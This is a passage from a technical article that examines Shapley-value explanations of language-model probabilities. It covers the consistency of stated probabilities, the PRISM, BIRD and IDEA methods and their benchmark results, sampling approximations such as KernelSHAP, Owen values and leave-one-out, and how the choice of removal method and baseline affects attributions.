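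Both explanations satisfy local accuracy despite the conflict. If the base values are 10% for default and 90% for repayment, the contributions add up to +50 points for default and −40 for repayment. If the two probabilities always summed to 100%, each input's contributions to them would be equal and opposite. Averaging the stated chance of default with 100% minus the stated chance of repayment ensures this, because it gives a single chance of default for each coalition, here 55% for the full set of inputs.

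Li and colleagues measured such conflicts on 160 items, each with three possible labels. They asked whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. The sums of Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities were off by 0.122 on average, and those of its first-token probabilities for "yes" and "no" were off by 0.293. The stated pairs summed to 1.054 on average and the token pairs to 0.736. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation.

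Newer models do better on simple checks of this kind. Potash tested seven recent models, and each had a median miss of at most 0.02. Some failed a harder test, the law of total probability, which requires the overall probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

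Some of the inconsistency in stated probabilities may arise when a model generates the text of its answer. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent probabilities from models' internal representations. Contributions to a stated probability explain only the number in the text, which may differ from a probability recovered from those representations.

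The law of total probability matters for Shapley values because many explanations average over the possible values of a hidden input. Suppose half of all applicants have a job, and the model states a 10% chance of default for those with a job and 50% for those without. If an applicant's employment is hidden, a model that follows the law would state 30%, and learning that the applicant has a job would contribute −20 points. If the model states 40% instead, the contribution is −30 points. Both explanations add up to 10%, but 10 points of the second contribution come from how the model treats missing information.

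Nan and colleagues warn of this bias in medical questions, where a model may overestimate a person's risk just because the prompt marks some facts as "unknown". Their version for tables replaces missing values with those of a reference person, such as an age of 40. A contribution for "age 79" then measures the effect of being 79 rather than 40, not the effect of learning the person's age.

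## Does adding up contributions give a better probability than asking for one?

An explanation normally starts from a model's answer and divides it among the inputs. Nan and colleagues do the reverse with a method called PRISM (Probability Reconstruction via Shapley Measures). They collect contributions from a language model and add them up to get a new probability estimate. In their tests, PRISM usually ranked cases a little better than the model's direct answers did, but most of the differences were within the margin of error, and adding up the contributions is unlikely to be what improved the ranking.

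### How PRISM builds an estimate

To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, PRISM takes these steps:

1. Choose one factor, such as an age of 79. Put all the factors in a random order and keep those that come before the age.
2. In a single query, describe the patient once without the age and once with it, and ask for both probabilities.
3. Convert both to log-odds and subtract.
4. Repeat with new random orders. The average difference is the contribution of the age.
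5. Do the same for the other factors, add all the contributions to a base value, and convert the total back to a probability.

Suppose the model outputs 10% without the age and 20% with it in one comparison, and 30% and 50% in another. The differences in log-odds are 0.81 and 0.85, so the age contributes their average, 0.83, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

The version for tables puts ten such pairs into one query. It fills hidden cells with a reference person's values to avoid the bias from "unknown" entries. For strokes, the reference person is a 40-year-old man who has never smoked and has no hypertension or heart disease. The model also gives each row a risk score from 1 to 10 instead of a probability, so the contributions depend on how scores are converted to log-odds. If 2 means 20%, 3 means 30% and so on, going from 2 to 3 adds 0.54 to the log-odds, while going from 5 to 6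 adds 0.41.

A language model first summarises a text, such as a market report, into factors. The next prompt contains some background, a request for a score, and one added factor, with an instruction to change the score only if the new information directly affects the estimate. This instruction probably turns many small effects into zeros.

The paper works through the case of an 82-year-old woman who did have a stroke.

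| | Log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base value (1%) | −4.595 | start at 1 to 99 |
| Hypertension | +1.64 | × 5.2 |
| Age 82 | +1.17 | × 3.2 |
| Smokes | +0.85 | × 2.3 |
| Heart disease | +0.66 | × 1.9 |
| Female | −0.08 | × 0.92 |
| Five other factors | 0 | × 1 |
| Total | −0.355 | 0.70 to 1 |

The contributions add up to 4.24, and odds of 0.70 to 1 are a probability of about 41%.

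That figure depends heavily on the base value. The 1% is meant to be the reference person's risk, but in the paper's appendix, the model's estimate of that risk averaged 0.1% over five queries. Starting from 0.1% gives the woman a risk of 6.5%. The contributions measure the distance from a healthy 40-year-old, whose risk is below average, so it would be a mistake to start from the share of stroke patients in the dataset, 4.87%, which would give 78%.

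### Explaining an answer and replacing it

In one of the paper's hospital examples, the model's direct answer is a 35% chance that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, while PRISM's total is 79%. The total would have a gap of 44 percentage points as an explanation of the direct answer, but it has none as a new estimate, since that estimate is defined as the total.

PRISM therefore satisfies local accuracy automatically, because it gets its probability by adding up the contributions. This doesn't show whether 79% is a better forecast than 35%. The patient was readmitted, which favours 79%, but one case can't settle it, since events with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time.

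The contributions also show only how PRISM arrived at 79%, not why the model gave 35% when asked directly. A hospital that uses the model's direct answers and wants to audit them would still need an explanation whose total is 35%.

### Results on tables

Nan and colleagues tested PRISM on four public datasets covering income in the 1994 US census, heart disease, strokes, and loan defaults. They drew 300 cases from each dataset, half of them positive. They used ten random orders per factor and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

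The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table also includes BIRD, an earlier method that combines factors.

| Test | Model | One direct answer | Average of ten | BIRD | PRISM (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.851 (0.022) |
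| Heart disease | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.816 (0.025) |
| Stroke | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.814 (0.031) |
| Loan default | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.655 (0.031) |
| Income | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.876 (0.020) |
| Heart disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.844 (0.022) |
| Stroke | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.803 | 0.826 (0.025) |
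| Loan default | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.654 (0.031) |

The researchers also tried asking for answers in words such as "likely", asking for the chance of both the event and its opposite, and including 10 or 20 solved examples in the prompt. PRISM had the highest AUROC in six of the eight rows. In the other two, both for stroke, some form of direct answer did slightly better.

PRISM's lead over the average of ten direct answers exceeds two standard errors only for loans with Gemini, where the direct answers were barely better than guessing. Even in that case, prompts with 20 solved examples reached 0.626, within one standard error of PRISM's score. The paper gives standard errors only for PRISM. Since every method rated the same cases, a case-by-case comparison might show that some of the smaller differences are real, but the paper doesn't report one.

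With GPT-4.1-mini, the baseline of asking about both the event and its opposite has the same three scores for income as for strokes, to three decimals. This is probably a copying error and needs checking.

### Hospital notes, wine, apples and football

For the readmission test, Nan and colleagues used the discharge notes of 200 patients from MIMIC-III, a hospital database. They write that PRISM "achieves consistently higher performance", but their results are mixed.

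| Model | Method | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Average of five direct answers | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PRISM | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.688 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five direct answers | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PRISM | 0.659 | 0.673 | 0.674 |

AUPRC is higher when a method ranks the patients who were readmitted near the top of the list. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who were readmitted with the share of readmitted patients who were flagged. PRISM scored highest on F1 with both models and on AUPRC with one, but it trailed on AUROC with both. With GPT-4.1-mini, even a single direct answer had a higher AUROC (0.635) than PRISM. For 200 cases, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.65 is about 0.04, so none of the AUROC differences is strong evidence that one method is better.

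The largest gain came from a test with three kinds of wine. PRISM identified 61.3% correctly, against 43.7% for one direct answer and 45.3% for a majority vote of ten answers. The researchers think paired comparisons reveal small differences between similar wines. The base values could also have affected the result, because raising one wine's base value can make it the top choice.

Two smaller studies are better read as illustrations. One used an industry report to predict whether the prices of different kinds of apple would rise. Honeycrisp got a 51% probability of a rise and Granny Smith 9%. Honeycrisp's price then rose the most and Granny Smith's fell the most. But some contributions look odd. Both apples' summaries list the same rising costs of labour and fertiliser, yet costs contribute +0.26 for Honeycrisp and −0.37 for Granny Smith. Nan and colleagues see such reversals as a sign that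 PRISM takes context into account, but they could equally be noise. The only way to tell is to measure how much each contribution varies over repeated runs.

The other study covered ten football matches. For Manchester City at home to Tottenham, the direct answer was a 65% chance of a home win and PRISM's was 44%. City lost. The five contributions add up to −0.24, so the base value must have been 50%. But the prompts named the teams and the venue, and from these alone the model might well have given City a better than even chance, which a base value of 50% would ignore. With a base value of 60%, the same contributions would give 54%, so part of the disagreement may come from the base value rather than the factors.

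The estimates are also slow to produce. A stroke case with ten factors requires ten queries and 200 ratings. Each case took 92.7 seconds on average, so 300 cases would take almost eight hours if run one after another. An apple forecast took about 330 seconds.

### Ranking and calibration

A method can rank cases well and still give probabilities that are far too high or too low. The four stroke cases printed in the paper show why AUROC can't detect this.

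| Case | Had a stroke | Base value 1% | Base value 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 41% | 6.5% |
| 2 | No | 11% | 1.2% |
| 3 | Yes | 37% | 5.5% |
| 4 | No | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Both columns put the cases in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. A base value shared by all cases shifts every log-odds total by the same amount, so it can't affect AUPRC or the best F1 either, as Nan and colleagues acknowledge. These scores therefore can't show whether the woman's risk was nearer 41% or 6.5%.

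Checking calibration would settle this question. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 40% of the cases rated 40% turn out positive. In the paper's appendix, the researchers test this by sorting cases into groups by predicted probability and plotting each group's average prediction against its share of positive cases. Since half of the test cases are positive by design, they reweight the cases to match the share of positives in the original datasets. In the stroke data, a group of 50 patients with strokes and 10 without then counts as 20% positive instead of 83%.

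According to the appendix, PRISM's curves lie close to the ideal line for income and heart disease, and closer than those of the other methods for strokes and loans. The appendix defines a calibration error, but its discussion gives no values for it, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper also says that calibration is good "if a proper base logit is selected". This matters because choosing the base value after looking at the curve would make the overall level fit, though it could not correct the spread. If all the contributions were twice as large as they should be, no base value would make both the high and the low predictions right.

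### BIRD and its successors

PRISM's closest rival also adds log-odds, but it fits them to many ratings instead of calculating Shapley values. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, consider questions such as whether to build a charging station at a certain place. A language model first lists relevant factors and their possible values, and says which answer each value supports. It then rates 128 random combinations of values in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD turns the words into numbers and searches for one probability pⱼ per factor value that reproduces the ratings as closely as possible through

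P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / [p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]

This method adds log-odds, starting from a base value of 50%. If two factors have probabilities of 75% and 60%, their log-odds are 1.10 and 0.41, and the total of 1.50 gives a probability of 82%.

The sum is exact only when every factor is known. If a factor is unknown, BIRD averages the probabilities over its possible values. For example, suppose two known factors add up to 82%, and a third, unknown factor could be worth 0.75 or 0.25. The probability would be 93% in the first case and 60% in the second, so BIRD's estimate is their average, about 77%, rather than 82%.

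BIRD's formula can also count the same evidence twice. If a high income and a stable job each raise the chance of repayment from 50% to 75%, the formula gives 90% for both together. But the two factors may be largely the same evidence, so that a model given both still outputs 75%. Shapley values handle this correctly. Whichever factor is added second contributes nothing, so each gets half of the 1.10 increase in log-odds, and the total is again 75%. BIRD's fitting can lower both values to match, but then each factor raises the probability too little when it is present alone.

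Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, criticise BIRD for this assumption of independence and for returning "unknown" when none of its factors fits a case. Their method generates many more factors, and averages the results of an additive model and a network in which related factors share a common cause. With the same language model, its F1 score for judging which of two conditions better supports an outcome was 0.606, against 0.526 for BIRD. In a test with a smaller language model, removing the additive model lowered the score by 0.093 and removing the network lowered it by only 0.014, so the method relied mainly on simple addition.

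Adding up contributions was slightly less accurate than asking for an answer directly in a test by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*. They fit a log-odds model to a language model's verbal ratings, with a weight for each factor and an extra term for each pair of factors, and learned what number each phrase stands for. With Qwen-3-32B, the full method chose the right answer 78.6% of the time on five datasets. Removing the pair terms, which leaves pure addition, lowered this to 71.0%, compared with 73.2% for direct answers. The drop was largest for stock movements, from 69.3% to 51.7%, and small for commonsense questions, from 95.1% to 92.4%. Pure addition was still much better than direct answers at judging which of two conditions gives stronger support, with an F1 of 0.644 against 0.387.

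This isn't direct evidence against PRISM, because the additive version of IDEA gives each factor the same weight in every case, while a factor's Shapley contribution can vary with the other factors in the case. In the loan data, an income above $120,000 contributes −0.65 on average to the log-odds of default when the loan exceeds $30,000, but −0.26 when the loan is below $10,000.

A separate method, also called *PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses the language model only to extract factors from news texts. It treats repeated extractions as noisy measurements and makes the forecast with a statistical model, so it never asks the language model for a probability.

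### Comparison, averaging or addition?

Shapley addition itself is unlikely to improve the estimate, given the cancellation proof. If every coalition had one rating, the total would be the model's rating of the complete case. In the stroke test, only about 10 of the 200 ratings per patient are of the complete case, because a given factor comes last in one order out of ten. If the ratings were consistent, the partial cases would add only sampling noise, because PRISM draws new orders for each factor. Any improvement must then come from how PRISM prompts the model about the cases, or from ratings that change with the comparison and so don't cancel in the sum.

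BIRD and IDEA fit one set of weights to many ratings, so a single odd rating has little influence on the estimate, even if it is the rating of the case in question. Adding up contributions can help in these methods by smoothing out errors. Shapley values don't do this, because local accuracy ties their total to the rating of the complete case.

Averaging explains about half of PRISM's gain with GPT-4.1-mini and almost none of its gain with Gemini. Across the four tables, PRISM's AUROC with GPT-4.1-mini was on average 0.032 higher than that of a single direct answer, while averaging ten direct answers raised AUROC by 0.015. With Gemini, PRISM gained 0.040 and averaging gained 0.001. Averaging more answers would probably not close the gap, because ten answers did no better overall than five with either model. Averaging reduces the noise in single scores, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge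 Improvement Techniques* (2026) notes, but it can't separate two patients if the model gives both 35% every time.

PRISM's totals take many more values than that. The finer differences help only if they contain information about the patients, because breaking ties at random doesn't raise the expected AUROC.

There is better evidence that comparison helps. Feng and colleagues collected 350 pairs of conditions, and people judged which condition in each pair better supported an outcome, or whether both supported it equally. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1.

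| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| Direct probability for each condition | 0.303 |
| Model sees both conditions and picks one | 0.511 |
| BIRD with fixed values of 25%, 50% and 75% | 0.568 |
| BIRD with fitted values | 0.588 |

Showing the model both conditions and asking it to choose achieves most of BIRD's improvement over direct answers, but that task is easier because the model doesn't have to produce probabilities. BIRD with fixed values does even better, without having the model compare conditions. When all the factors are known, it multiplies the odds by 3 for each factor in favour and divides them by 3 for each factor against. Much of the benefit may come from having the model list the considerations and say whether each one counts for or against.

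Neither finding transfers directly to PRISM, because PRISM compares a patient with a partial description of the same patient, not with another patient. For tables, PRISM also changes several other things at once: it uses scores from 1 to 10, puts 20 records into one query, and averages log-odds instead of probabilities.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same model, cases, scale and number of ratings for four estimates:

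- the average log-odds when the model rates the complete case alone;
- the average difference in log-odds when the model rates the complete case next to the reference person;
- PRISM's total;
- the prediction of an additive model fitted to separate ratings of partial cases.

If the second estimate did as well as PRISM, comparison would be enough and dividing the case into factors would not improve the probability. If the first did as well, the gain would come from averaging or from the new scale. If the fourth did better than the first, that would suggest smoothing accounts for the difference.

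Such an experiment should also fix the base value in advance and report calibration errors. Larger tests are feasible. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) measured the ranking and calibration of direct predictions on 31 tabular datasets, with up to 1,000 rows from each.

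## Do faster approximations keep the sum exact?

An exact calculation for a prompt of 50 words would need the values of about 10¹⁵ coalitions. Explanations of long prompts therefore use only a few hundred or a few thousand, and some of these approximations lose local accuracy. This can happen even if the software stores one value for each coalition it evaluates, so that repeated calls add no noise. Local accuracy then depends on how the method combines the values.

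### Shared and separate orders

The most direct shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The marginal contributions along any complete order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so even a single order gives the exact total. In the loan example, the model returns 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with A, 0.20 with B and 0.60 with both. If A comes first, A contributes 0.20 and B contributes 0.30, for a total of 0.50. Averaging over more orders brings A's contribution closer to 0.30 and B's closer to 0.20, but the total stays at 0.50.

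The total can be wrong if each input gets its own random order.

| Order used for A | Order used for B | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A first | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A first | B first | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B first | A first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B first | B first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The four totals average 0.50, but half of them are off by 0.20. With ten separate orders per input, the total still has a standard deviation of about 0.045. As with stored answers, sharing the orders makes the errors cancel in the total but doesn't make any single contribution more accurate.

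Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley sampling values, that estimates each input's contribution separately. The algorithm in Nan and colleagues' appendix shows that PRISM does the same. The appendix also proves that the contributions add up exactly when averaged over all possible orders (3.6 million for ten factors), but the proof doesn't cover the sampled version.

Shared orders could also require fewer ratings. PRISM makes 200 ratings for ten factors with ten draws each. Ten shared orders pass through at most 92 different coalitions, since they all start with the empty one and end with the full one. PRISM couldn't reduce its ratings this way, because it compares coalitions side by side and rates a coalition again each time it appears in a comparison. Shared orders would still remove the sampling error from PRISM's total, but not the gap that arises when a coalition's rating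 changes with the comparison.

### KernelSHAP's constraint

Lundberg and Lee's own shortcut, KernelSHAP, finds the contributions by regression. It looks for the φᵢ that bring the additive model as close as possible to v(S) on the sampled coalitions, and gives each coalition the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that fitting all the coalitions with these weights gives the Shapley values. For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, so their weight is infinite, and the additive model must match both exactly. Software can't use infinite weights, so it imposes the two conditions as constraints instead.

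Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give a formula for the result. It amounts to fitting the contributions without the constraint on their total, then dividing the gap between their sum and the required total among the inputs. In the loan example, the only coalitions left to fit are A alone and B alone. They give contributions of 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30, or 0.20 less than the required 0.50. Both coalitions have the same weight, so each input receives half of the gap, which gives the exact Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.20. With more inputs and only a sample of the coalitions, the total is still exact but the contributions are estimates.

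### Owen values for grouped text

Another way to save calls is to use a document's structure. In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended Shapley's rule to players who belong to groups. His version, the Owen value, averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. These are still complete orders, so Owen values add up exactly, but SyntaxShap loses the exact sum because its orders are incomplete.

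The grouping can change the contributions a lot. Suppose an answer needs any two of three words, where words 1 and 2 are in one passage and word 3 is in another. The Shapley values are ⅓ each. Under Owen's rule, word 3 is added either before both of the others or after both, so it never completes the pair. Words 1 and 2 get ½ each and word 3 gets 0. Both sets of contributions add up to 1. With Owen values, the contributions of the words in a passage also add up to the contribution of the passage as a whole.

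Enouen and colleagues use this structure in TextGenSHAP. They score whole passages first, then the sentences in passages that score above a threshold, then the words in sentences that also score above it. Passages below the threshold enter each order as one block. In speed tests with ten documents and 100 sampled orders, ordinary Shapley estimates for every token took 12 to 20 hours per question. Grouping the text and checking whether the model would repeat an earlier answer before generating a new one reduced this to about an hour or less.

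Ordinary marginal contributions along these orders would add up exactly, but TextGenSHAP's published scores don't, because they ignore switches away from an answer.

The number of orders also affects the ranking of passages. On MIRACL's original labels, the area under the recall curve rose from 69.6 with three orders to 77.3 with 100. With ordinary marginal contributions, the total would already have been exact with three orders.

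### Training a network to predict the contributions

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues avoid most of the sampling with Seq2SHAP, a neural network that predicts the contributions. To train it, they ran a vision-language model on 512 coalitions per example and calculated KernelSHAP estimates from the results. The network learns to reproduce these estimates from the model's internal activations. For a new question, it predicts a contribution for every word piece and image region. The predictions don't normally add up to the required total, so a final step corrects the sum by shifting them all by the same amount.

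With Qwen3-VL-8B, this took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The paper counts two calls to the model, one with the full input and one with the text alone. The required total also depends on the output when every player is hidden, so a third call is needed unless a stored result can replace it.

The bias scores calculated from Seq2SHAP's contributions correlated at about 0.99 with those from KernelSHAP's. But each score averages over many contributions, so the correlation doesn't show that the individual contributions agree.

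The researchers tested three of Shapley's properties more directly, on 32 questions that the network hadn't seen in training. The questions had 802 players in total, or about 25 each. In the table, the gap is given as a fraction of the total being explained, and the other rows are in standard deviations of the contributions within a question. Each pair of figures shows the results for tolerances of 5% and 10%.

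| Test | Seq2SHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in the sum | 0.00000012 | 0.11 |
| Average contribution of players with almost no effect, ignoring sign | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.29 |
| Average difference between nearly interchangeable players | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.41 / 0.40 |

The comparison in the first row is misleading. Seq2SHAP's final step forces its contributions to add up to the same total that the test uses, so only rounding error remains. KernelSHAP has a similar constraint, but the researchers compared its contributions with a new evaluation of v(N). Its gap of 0.11 probably reflects a difference between two evaluations of the same input, and dividing by the total exaggerates that difference when the total is small.

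The other rows show that errors can remain when the sum is exact, though the tests are rough. A player counted as having almost no effect if its marginal contributions in the sampled coalitions stayed below 5% or 10% of the total. Only 5 players met the stricter condition and 22 met the looser one. An equal share among 25 players would be 4%, so a player could exceed that and still meet the stricter condition. Some of the contributions assigned to these players may therefore be correct.

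The comparison of similar players used 38 pairs at the stricter tolerance and 239 at the looser one. Seq2SHAP did better on this comparison, perhaps because KernelSHAP can give two identical players different estimates if they appear in different coalitions. The final shift can't explain the result, since adding the same amount to both players leaves their difference unchanged.

### Why a forced total is weak evidence

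Suppose three inputs have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0, and a network predicts 0.28, 0.16 and 0. The predictions sum to 0.44, which is 0.06 short of the required 0.50, so the shift adds 0.02 to each.

| Input | Shapley value | Prediction | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The sum is now exact, but B's contribution is still too low, and C now gets credit even though it has no effect. The network had predicted C's contribution correctly before the shift.

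The shift improves the predictions overall, reducing the sum of squared errors from 0.0020 to 0.0008. In general, the reduction equals the squared gap divided by the number of inputs, n. But the shift removes only the average error, which makes up 1/n of the expected squared error if the errors are independent and equally large. For 25 inputs, that is 4%. The other 96% comes from errors that cancel in the sum, so checking the total can't reveal them.

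Covert and Lee note that the values of the empty and full coalitions are enough to satisfy KernelSHAP's constraint. Someone could therefore make up all the contributions and, with two calls to the model, shift them to add up to exactly the right total. Rescaling scores to add up to 1, as TokenSHAP's successors do, gives even weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because it doesn't require the correct total.

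Repeating the calculation with new samples is a better test. Covert and Lee estimated the contributions to one income prediction 250 times and compared them with values from a much larger sample. Almost all of KernelSHAP's error was random variation between runs, even though every run had to satisfy the sum constraint. They also found that the estimates converge faster if each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, which contains all the inputs it leaves out. One can estimate the remaining variation during the calculation and stop when it is small enough.

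### Leave-one-out and sliding windows

Leave-one-out hides one input at a time, so 50 inputs need only 51 calls. In the loan example, hiding A lowers the output by 0.40 and hiding B lowers it by 0.30, for a total of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The method measures what each input adds when it comes last, and here both inputs add more in that position. The total can also be too low. If either of two passages is enough for the right answer, hiding one changes nothing, so both get zero.

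Naudot and colleagues show that leave-one-out still satisfies the symmetry and dummy axioms. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds the method up with techniques such as replacing the model with a smaller one. Approximating leave-one-out more closely can't make the sum exact, because even the exact leave-one-out scores don't satisfy local accuracy.

Sliding windows are a compromise between leave-one-out and the full calculation. The version in llmSHAP takes a few neighbouring inputs at a time, calculates their Shapley values while all the other inputs stay visible, and moves the window along by one. An input that falls in several windows gets the average of its values. With ten symptoms and a window of three, this takes at most 64 calls instead of 1,024.

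To prove that the contributions may not add up to the full set's value, Naudot and colleagues use a game with inputs a, b, c and d and a window of two. The coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} have value 1, the full set has value 2, and all others have value 0. The paper gives contributions of ½, ½, ¼ and 0, which total 1¼. However, these figures come from hiding the inputs outside the window, while the paper's algorithm keeps them visible and gives different numbers.

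| Input | Window {a, b} | Window {b, c} | Window {c, d} | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | | | 1 | 0.50 |
| b | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 0.67 |
| c | | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| d | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 2 |

The conclusion stands, since 3.25 is not 2. Symmetry fails as well, because a and c are interchangeable but get 1 and 0.75.

The contributions within each window add up, but each window has its own starting point. The window {c, d} starts with a and b visible, at a value of 1, so its contributions add up to the remaining 1. The other two windows start at 0, and the contributions in each add up to 2. Averaging the overlapping values doesn't correct for these different starting points. Owen values with the fixed groups {a, b} and {c, d} would be 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 2, though a and c still differ because they belong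 to different groups.

### Linear fits without a constraint

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a model's answer back to sentences in its source documents. It hides random sets of sentences, records the log-odds of the original answer each time, and fits an additive model whose weights become the sentences' scores. The method resembles KernelSHAP but does not force the fit to match the output for the full or the empty context. Each sentence has a 50% chance of being kept, so the fit mostly reflects contexts with about half of the sentences.

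If we fit the four log-odds in the loan example this way, the weights are 1.57 for A and 1.03 for B, the same as their Shapley values. But the constant term is −2.31 instead of the base value of −2.20, so the fit predicts a 57% chance of default with both inputs, while the model's output is 60%. With three or more inputs, the weights can also have the wrong total, because a fit that counts all coalitions equally gives Banzhaf values.

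ContextCite also uses LASSO, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. This lets it score 98 sentences from 32 model calls in one example, on the assumption that few sentences matter. The penalty also lowers the total. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) follows the same procedure with a penalty of 0.01. With enough random coalitions, this setting would move each weight about 0.04 closer to zero and set any smaller weight to zero. Ninety sentences that each add 0.03 to the log-odds would each score zero, although together they add 2.7.

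Such cases may be uncommon. On a summarization dataset and a question-answering dataset, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a small number of sentences usually mattered for a given statement. But they counted a sentence only if hiding it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two, so they could have missed many small effects.

ContextCite's tests of its scores don't check the total either. One is a removal test like MExGen's. The other adds up the scores of the visible sentences in random contexts and checks whether these sums rank the contexts in the same order as the answer's actual probabilities. Doubling every score would leave both results unchanged. The tests suit ContextCite's purpose of finding the sentences that led to a statement, but they don't show that a score is that sentence's exact share of the answer's log-odds.

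## Does an exact sum make the explanation correct?

Shapley contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output and the base value for every value function, so an exact sum doesn't show whether the base value was a sensible starting point or whether the model's outputs on partial inputs were meaningful. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise each input's influence. Shapley's rule determines only the last of these three choices.

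### Four ways to leave out a word

Suppose we want to explain a model's reaction to the review "The food was not good" and have to hide the word "not".

| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The food was good |
| Mask token | The food was ___ good, with a special token in the gap |
| Baseline text | The food was quite good |
| Sampling | Many versions with "very", "really", "not" and so on, whose outputs we average |

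Each method can lead to different contributions, and all of them add up.

Deletion works well here because it leaves a normal sentence, but it can make other text misleading. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that if every token is a separate input, deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0". Their method therefore removes a field's name and value together.

Researchers disagree about mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defends them as a way to remove a word's meaning without giving the model an unfamiliar input. That seems doubtful for models that never saw a mask token in training. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* raises this problem for models that read text from left to right, and reports that masks lowered the explanations' scores on a removal test. Blank inputs have a similar weakness.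 Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, replace hidden words with blank space and hidden video frames with zeros, but a model may treat a black frame as part of the video.

Replacing an input with an artificial value can give that input credit even when it hardly matters. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A classifier rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" 97.9% likely to be positive. Replacing the comma before "great" with a padding token lowered this to 89.0%, so the comma appears to multiply the odds by almost six.

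Kim and colleagues address this by sampling replacements. BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, gives each possible replacement a probability, and the method averages the classifier's outputs using those probabilities as weights. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the output to 45.7%, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.2%, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.1 percentage points. In 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding. They also extend the method to several words at once, so it could define the value of a coalition.

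One can sometimes check a removal method against a real input. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues hid whole images in several ways and compared the model's answers with its answers to the text alone. Blocking the model's attention to the image came closest to the text-only answers. The other methods still ranked 100 samples by language bias in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947, although individual contributions could differ more.

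### Strong earnings and stable earnings

A baseline text gives the model a complete sentence to start from. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain the output of FinBERT, a language model for financial text. Their score is the probability of positive sentiment minus the probability of negative sentiment. They compare a report of "strong earnings for this quarter" with the baseline "The company reported financial statement for this year", then repeat the calculation with "stable" instead of "strong".

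| | "Strong earnings" | "Stable earnings" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline text | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| "Strong" or "stable" | +0.95 | +0.57 |
| "Earnings" | +0.05 | +0.34 |
| "For this quarter" | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Full text | 0.94 | 0.87 |

"Earnings" gets much more credit next to "stable", which Chen and Guo attribute to "stable" being vague on its own. Both columns add up exactly, but the contributions also depend on replacing "earnings" with "financial statement" in the baseline. If the baseline had kept "earnings", that word would have been present in every coalition and its contribution would have been zero.

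Sarpong and Commey give a numerical example of this problem. A model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input contributes ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Both calculations are correct, and the contributions sum to 1 in each.

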